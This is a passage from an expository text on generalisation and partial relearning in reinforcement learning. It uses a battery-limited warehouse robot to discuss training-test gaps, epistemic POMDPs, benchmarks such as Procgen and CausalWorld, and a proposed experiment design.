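Suppose the robot trains only with a sound battery and the test uses a worn one. It starts at the charger with a crate aboard and 40 per cent charge, as in the first example. These are the results of four policies:

| Policy | Sound battery (training) | Worn battery (test) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out at once | 10 | −40 | 50 |
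| Charge first | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Set out, but turn back and charge if the first cell uses 4 points | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Give random commands until the battery is flat | About −50 | About −50 | About 0 |

The random policy has almost no gap because it learned nothing in training that could fail in the test. Ranking by gap also puts the second policy above the third, although the third does better with a sound battery and equally well with a worn one. The third policy's gap is 1 because the worn battery makes the task harder, so even a perfect policy scores one point less.

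Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods mainly by their test performance on specific kinds of problem. They would use the gap between training and test performance as a secondary measure, for example to choose between methods with similar test scores or to assure users that performance won't fall much after training.

### Why a guarantee needs more structure

The definition of a contextual MDP does not require the contexts to have anything in common. Suppose the robot trains in 100 warehouses and is then tested in a new one, where two identical doors lead out of the charging room. One leads to the bench and the other to a staircase, and the robot can't recover from a fall. Two families of warehouses could share the same 100 training warehouses but differ in which door leads to the bench in the new one. The training data are the same for both families, so any learner ends up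 with the same policy. If that policy picks the right door with probability 0.8 in one family, it picks the right door with probability 0.2 in the other.

No learning algorithm can avoid this problem. Kirk and colleagues make the same point without a formal proof, and conclude that any guarantee needs further assumptions about how the contexts are related. One of the structures they suggest is the factored MDP. If each mechanism has its own part of the context, the transition rule is

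$$P(s' \mid s, a, c) = \prod_i P_i(s'_i \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, a, c_i).$$

A sparse shift then changes only a few of the numbers $c_i$, which play the role of the change factors in AdaRL. This formula makes the argument for partial relearning precise, but it doesn't by itself guarantee zero-shot transfer. If $c_i$ takes a value that never occurred in training, the agent may not have learned the corresponding rule.

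Symmetry is another kind of structure, and it can provide such a guarantee. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. The arm trains with its shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested at every angle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which action is best. For an infinitely wide neural network, they prove that the policy will probably be optimal at every angle if

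- the values it learns from have the same symmetry as the training positions,
- those values lead to optimal actions in training, and
- the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin.

The values themselves can be far too low without harming the result, whereas smaller errors that break the symmetry can make the policy fail.

A worn battery also has a less obvious symmetry. A robot with 60 per cent charge and a doubled drain rate can drive exactly as far as one with 30 per cent charge and a normal drain rate. A policy that depended only on the remaining driving distance would handle both cases correctly, but the robot would need to know its current drain rate to calculate that distance.

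A third approach is to limit the size of the shift. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add up the value that an agent loses by choosing worse actions than it could have, and compare this loss in training and deployment. They split the difference into a part caused by the change in the environment and a part caused by the learning algorithm. The first part is at most

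$$L_s H\, W_1(p_0^\dagger, p_0) + H^2 L_s (L_p + 1)\, W_1(p^\dagger, p),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $p_0$ and $p$ are the distributions of starting states and transitions in training, and $p_0^\dagger$ and $p^\dagger$ are those in deployment. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It therefore treats a prediction of 4.8 as close to a true value of 5.2, unlike the measure in the simulation lemma. The constants $L_s$ and $L_p$ limit how sharply values respond to a change in the state and how sharply the distribution of states responds to a change in the transitions.

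For the robot, $L_s$ is large. One cell from the charger, a robot carrying nothing gets home with one point of charge but is stranded with none, a difference of 50. For a trip of 20 steps, the bound is then at least 400 × 50 = 20,000 for each percentage point by which the transitions differ. The total loss over such a trip can't exceed 20 × 60 = 1,200, so the bound is no help for this task. It would be more useful for tasks where a small change in the state never has a large effect on the outcome.

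### How limited training hides part of a task

In the robot example, the third policy turns back if the first cell uses too much charge. Training gives the agent no reason to learn this policy, because with sound batteries it behaves exactly like setting out at once. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain why an agent should learn policies of this kind anyway.

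One of their examples is a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so an agent that maximises its training reward will rely on maps. But if it reads only 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

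The map contains all the information the zookeeper needs, so in the formal sense nothing about the task is hidden. The agent doesn't fully know how to read maps, however, and this has the same effect as hiding the otters' location. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with what they call the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state, and here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. The agent starts with a prior belief about possible environments and updates it using the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Each test episode then takes place in an environment $M$ drawn from this belief, and the agent isn't told which one. A policy's expected return is

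$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr].$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the expected test return if the prior is correct.

Suppose the robot assigns probability $p$ to its battery being worn. Setting out at once is worth $10 - 50p$, charging first is worth 9, and checking the first cell is worth $10 - p$. The check is the best of the three for every $p$ between 0 and 1. Without the check, charging first is as good as setting out at once when the chance of wear is only 2 per cent.

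Their second example turns image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is. A wrong guess costs one point and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct guess ends the episode. Suppose that for a new picture the agent's probabilities are 0.6 for a shirt, 0.3 for a coat and 0.1 for a dress, and that it has at most 20 guesses:

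- An agent that always repeats its best guess loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average.
- An agent that tries the three labels in order of probability loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points.
- An agent without a memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It loses about 1.7 points.

An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning never has to learn what to do after a mistake, because its first guess on the training pictures is always right. In the experiment, agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or worked through the labels in order, did better than the standard agent on new pictures, even though their training performance was the same.

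Ghosh and colleagues also developed LEEP, a practical method that trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The combined policy can still choose an action if any one of the policies favours it. On new levels of four video games, LEEP with four policies outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. This is good evidence that taking uncertainty into account helps, even without a causal model. But four policies only crudely approximate what an agent should believe about its environment.

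### When the agent doesn't know which mechanism changed

The same reasoning applies to an agent that has to diagnose a shift. Suppose the robot's round trips now use 60 points of charge instead of 30, and a worn battery and worn tyres are equally likely causes. The robot can ask a technician for a new battery or new tyres, and it gets a reward of 10 for the right request and −10 for the wrong one. It can first drive one cell and measure the charge used per command, which identifies the cause but reduces its reward by 1.

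If the robot knew the cause, it would never run the test, so the test is suboptimal in both possible environments. But when the robot doesn't know the cause, testing first earns 9 on average, while asking for a part immediately earns 0. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy under uncertainty may include actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. An agent that picks the most likely diagnosis and plans as if it were certain will never take such actions.

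If shifts are sparse, an agent has less to relearn, and assuming sparsity can also help it diagnose what changed faster. Suppose there are ten mechanisms and each has either stayed the same or changed in one known way. There are then $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possibilities, but only 11 if at most one mechanism has changed. An agent that learns from yes-or-no observations could need ten observations to distinguish among the 1,024 possibilities, but only four for the 11. But if two mechanisms have changed and the agent has ruled this out in advance, more data will not lead it to the correct diagnosis.

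### Adaptation measured by data or regret

Ghosh and colleagues judge a policy by a single episode, which discourages experiments that lose many points. Suppose a diagnosis loses the robot 3 points but saves it 1 point on every later trip by avoiding an unnecessary charging stop. The diagnosis isn't worthwhile for a single trip, but the savings make up for the loss after three. An agent that keeps working in the new environment should therefore be judged over many episodes.

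One measure is the amount of new data the agent needs before it performs well. Another is regret, the reward lost while learning. Over $K$ trips, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\bigr),$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible value and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent uses on trip $k$.

The two measures can rank robots differently. Suppose one robot is stranded on its first trip with a worn battery, scoring −40 instead of 9, and then makes no further mistakes. A second robot makes an unnecessary charging stop on each of its first 60 trips, scoring 8 each time. The first robot learns the best policy after one trip but has a regret of 49. The second needs 60 trips, but its regret stays below 49 until trip 49. If any score within one point of the best counts as good performance, the second robot has nothing to learn.

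Different fields emphasise different parts of this process. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many environments to learn quickly in a new one, so researchers typically measure its performance after a small, fixed amount of new data. In continual learning, the agent moves through a series of environments, and researchers may also check whether it still performs well in the earlier ones.

Zero-shot transfer is how well an agent performs before it receives any new data, and adaptation is how quickly it improves as it receives more. An agent that starts well has less to learn and is less likely to cause damage while learning. *Before We Adapt* (2026) treats zero-shot transfer as a bottleneck for world models in continual learning. It distinguishes physical from behavioural context, and varies the physical context and the form of the observations to find out which factors limit reuse without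 further training.

A good starting point also has practical advantages. Kirk and colleagues point out that checking a policy before a high-stakes use is expensive and will probably have to be repeated after every update. Partial relearning would not avoid these checks, because even if only the drain rule has changed, the new policy may differ from the old one in many states.

### What a zero-shot version of the argument would need

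The argument for partial relearning is mainly about adaptation. The agent still has to learn the changed module, so the argument gives no reason to expect good performance before new data arrive.

For a worn battery, a zero-shot version would need three further conditions:

1. The agent already knows how the mechanism behaves in its new form, either because training included similar batteries or because it has learned a formula that extends to them.
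2. It can tell which form it is facing before it makes a costly mistake.
3. It has a policy for that form, or can compute one immediately.

The robot that checks the first cell can meet all three conditions. To do so, it needs experience with worn batteries or a formula that covers them, and a charge meter that shows the difference after one command. If the battery drained normally for nine cells and then failed, the second condition would not hold.

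The agent doesn't need the second condition if one policy is good enough in every context. Charging first is good enough as long as drain no more than triples, because a round trip then uses at most 90 points. Malik and colleagues' Proximity conditions concern shared policies like this one. Mutti and colleagues' theorem on systematic generalisation instead requires shared mechanisms to explain nearly all of the dynamics.

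The boundary between zero-shot transfer and adaptation also depends on what counts as an episode. Suppose the robot has a memory and needs five trips to learn the new drain rate. If each trip is an episode and the memory is cleared between episodes, the robot can't learn the rate without further training. If an episode is a month of work, the robot can learn the rate within one episode, and this counts as zero-shot transfer. Studies should therefore report how many interactions an agent had with the new environment, whichever label they use.

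Some new situations require no adaptation because the agent could have practised them in training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it during training. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in any test that starts from one of them. In a small world of four rooms, agents that explored for longer performed almost the same in training but did better from new starting points. They also did better in new room layouts, which they could not have reached in training.

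With a sound battery, the robot can end up at the bench with no charge, and it can reach the low charge levels at which its motors weaken. More exploration would prepare it for these situations. But no command turns a sound battery into a worn one, so the robot cannot practise with a worn battery unless someone fits one.

### Keeping the skills but pursuing the wrong goal

All these measures use the agent's return, which doesn't show why an agent failed. Suppose the packing bench in every training warehouse has a red lamp above it, and the robot has learned to take crates to the lamp. In a new warehouse, the lamp is above a shelf. The robot charges, drives to the shelf without a mistake and returns safely with the crate. Its total reward is −1, the same as if it had charged and then stayed put. Its model of its battery and wheels is perfect, so relearning that model would not help.

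Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study what agents pursue in new situations after one or two stages of training. In each stage, an agent learned to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. The twelve objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second.

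The researchers then put each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs in 100 mazes each, including objects with colours and shapes that had not appeared in training. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose, so the choices could have been erratic.

In fact they were largely consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

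$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, but those preferences also depended on the whole training history, not just the last goal. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent pursued.

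This matters for partial relearning because an agent that relearns after each shift also trains in stages. If its task changes along with its environment, it may keep pursuing an old goal after relearning. But the study changed only the rewarded object, not the rules of movement, and its agents were ordinary networks without a world model. It does not show whether an agent with a separate reward module would have the same problem. An experiment to test this would have to record which goal the agent reached as well as its return.

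### Benchmarks with generated levels

Many benchmarks test generalisation by generating a large number of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A random seed determines each level's layout, images and object positions. On the easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is tested on the full range of levels. On the hard setting, it trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps.

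Agents strongly overfitted to small sets of training levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels, so the problem with the random policy also occurs with trained agents. In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order. They seemed to make good progress, but when the levels came in a random order, almost nothing they had learned carried over.

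Procgen is a useful test of whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but poorly suited to testing partial relearning. According to Kirk and colleagues, its levels differ in their starting states and observations but not in their dynamics. The agent therefore has no changed mechanism to relearn.

Kirk and colleagues criticise relying purely on generated levels. A researcher who can choose only the seed can vary the number of training levels but can't change one factor and keep the others fixed. If an agent fails on a new level, the cause could be the layout, the colours or an unfamiliar combination of objects. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated content with factors that researchers can control.

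Controllable factors make several different tests possible. Suppose an agent trains in environments where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity is fixed at 1, and in others where gravity varies over the same range while friction is fixed at 1. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Test environment | Friction | Gravity | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training set | 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
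| New combination of familiar values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| Values outside the training range | 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation |

A correctly divided model should have its clearest advantage in the second case, but may do no better than a single network in the third. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) changes only the dynamics and tests interpolation and extrapolation separately. It is a more relevant test than Procgen, but it allows no updates to the agent's parameters, so it measures zero-shot transfer rather than relearning.

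Few benchmarks focus on dynamics. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 19 could vary the dynamics, and only one of those varied the dynamics alone. They suggest this is partly because it's easier to change how a simulator looks, or where its objects start, than to build one with adjustable physics.

### A benchmark with controllable causes

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that comes much closer to what partial relearning requires. A simulated three-fingered robot moves blocks to fill a target shape, and its score is the fraction filled. Researchers can intervene on variables including gravity, friction, the blocks' masses and sizes, the colours and the goal, either one at a time or together.

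Each variable has two separate ranges, A and B. These are some of them, in the simulator's units:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Strength of gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |

An agent can train with every variable in range A and then be tested with only the block's mass drawn from range B. If its score falls, the change in mass is the cause. Kirk and colleagues found that CausalWorld was the only environment in their survey that made it easy to test changes in the dynamics, observations, reward and starting state together.

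Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents on four tasks, using three standard model-free algorithms. With enough experience, agents learned to push, pick up and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. Agents that always trained with the same starting position and goal could push blocks from new starting positions but did poorly with new goals. Varying the goal during training solved that problem.

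When every variable changed at once in each episode, the agents rarely had any significant success, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents needed more data, or that no single strategy works for all values of the variables an agent can't see. The second explanation fits Ghosh and colleagues' analysis, because an agent that can't see a block's mass may have to push the block a little and then adjust.

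These results give reason for caution about simply adding variety to training, but they come from algorithms without a world model or any separation into mechanisms. The tests measured performance after a change, not how quickly the agents recovered. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) reported that no earlier research had used the benchmark mainly to study transfer and the order of training tasks.

Changing a single variable in CausalWorld can affect more than one mechanism. A block's mass appears in the rule for that block's movement, while gravity affects every block and every finger. As in Cartpole, changing gravity is a sparse shift only if gravity is a variable in the model, so researchers would have to decide how to divide the environment into mechanisms before seeing any results.

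### An experiment on partial relearning

Earlier studies have covered parts of the experiment needed to test the argument. Lei and colleagues compared replacing one rule with retraining a whole model, but their particle experiment had no rewards. Huang and colleagues measured rewards and tested their method without its causal graph, but they fixed the data at 50 samples for each new Cartpole environment. A full test would change one mechanism at a time and measure how much data each agent needs before it acts well again.

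It could start in a small simulated warehouse with ten mechanisms, where researchers know every rule and can calculate the best policy exactly. The same comparison could then use CausalWorld's pushing task, which standard agents can already learn. These agents would take part:

- **Partial relearner:** a model with one module for each mechanism, which has to find the changed module and updates only that one.
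- **Informed partial relearner:** the same model, but told which mechanism changed.
- **Full modular relearner:** the same model, updating every module.
- **Wrongly divided model:** equally many modules, but built on mixed variables, such as the sum and difference of location and charge.
- **Single network:** one model of the whole transition, updating all its parameters.
- **Network with memory:** a policy trained in many environments, which can adapt within an episode but doesn't update its parameters.
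- **New learner:** a model that starts from nothing after the shift.

For a fair comparison, the first five agents need the same training data, about the same number of parameters, the same planning method and equal tuning effort. They should also perform equally well before the shift, because a better starting model could easily be mistaken for faster relearning. The network with memory needs a comparable range of training environments, so the other pretrained agents should train in those too.

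Researchers would then change each of the ten mechanisms in turn. They should include both changes to a rule, such as a worn battery, and changes to the distribution of a cause, such as more frequent crates, because in theory causal models adapt faster mainly after the second kind. Further tests would leave a rule unchanged but give it unfamiliar inputs, such as crates heavier than any in training. Without these tests, researchers might mistake an agent's failure on new inputs for trouble finding the changed mechanism.

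The main measure would be the number of samples to recovery. Let $V_0$ be the agent's return just after the shift, $V_n$ its return after $n$ new samples, and $V^*$ the best possible return in the new environment. The agent has recovered once

$$V_n \ge V_0 + 0.95\,(V^* - V_0)$$

and its return stays above this level. A robot that starts at −40 and could reach 9 has recovered when it averages at least 6.55. Because agents with different starting returns would have different targets, the experiment should also use one fixed target for all of them. It should report the whole learning curve and the regret as well, along with the error on changed and unchanged mechanisms separately and the goal that the agent reached.

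Dense shifts, which change many mechanisms at once, would serve as a control. Researchers would change one, two, five and then all ten mechanisms while keeping the total size of the shift constant. They could measure that size with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up across mechanisms, so one mechanism could change by 1.0 or all ten by 0.1 each. In a simulator without randomness, the divergence between two different rules is infinite, so researchers would have to add some noise or match the shifts by how much they reduce the old policy's return.

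If the argument is right, the partial relearner's advantage over the single network should be largest when one mechanism changes and should shrink as more of them do. Other results would point to other explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The informed partial relearner recovers much faster than the uninformed one | Finding the change takes most of the data |
| Updating every module is as fast as updating one | Separate modules help, but selecting one to update does not |
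| The wrongly divided model recovers equally fast | Having modules helps, but they don't need to match the mechanisms |
| The advantage is just as large for dense shifts | The benefit does not come from sparsity |
| The network with memory recovers fastest, but only within its training range | Varied training replaces relearning for familiar kinds of change |
| Predictions recover quickly but the return does not | The difficulty lies in planning or in the agent's goal |

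The second result is quite plausible, because updating modules that are already correct may cost little.

A last test would introduce a second change each time the agent recovers from the first. Researchers would restore the first mechanism to its original form and alter another. This would expose an agent that had attributed the first change to the wrong mechanism.
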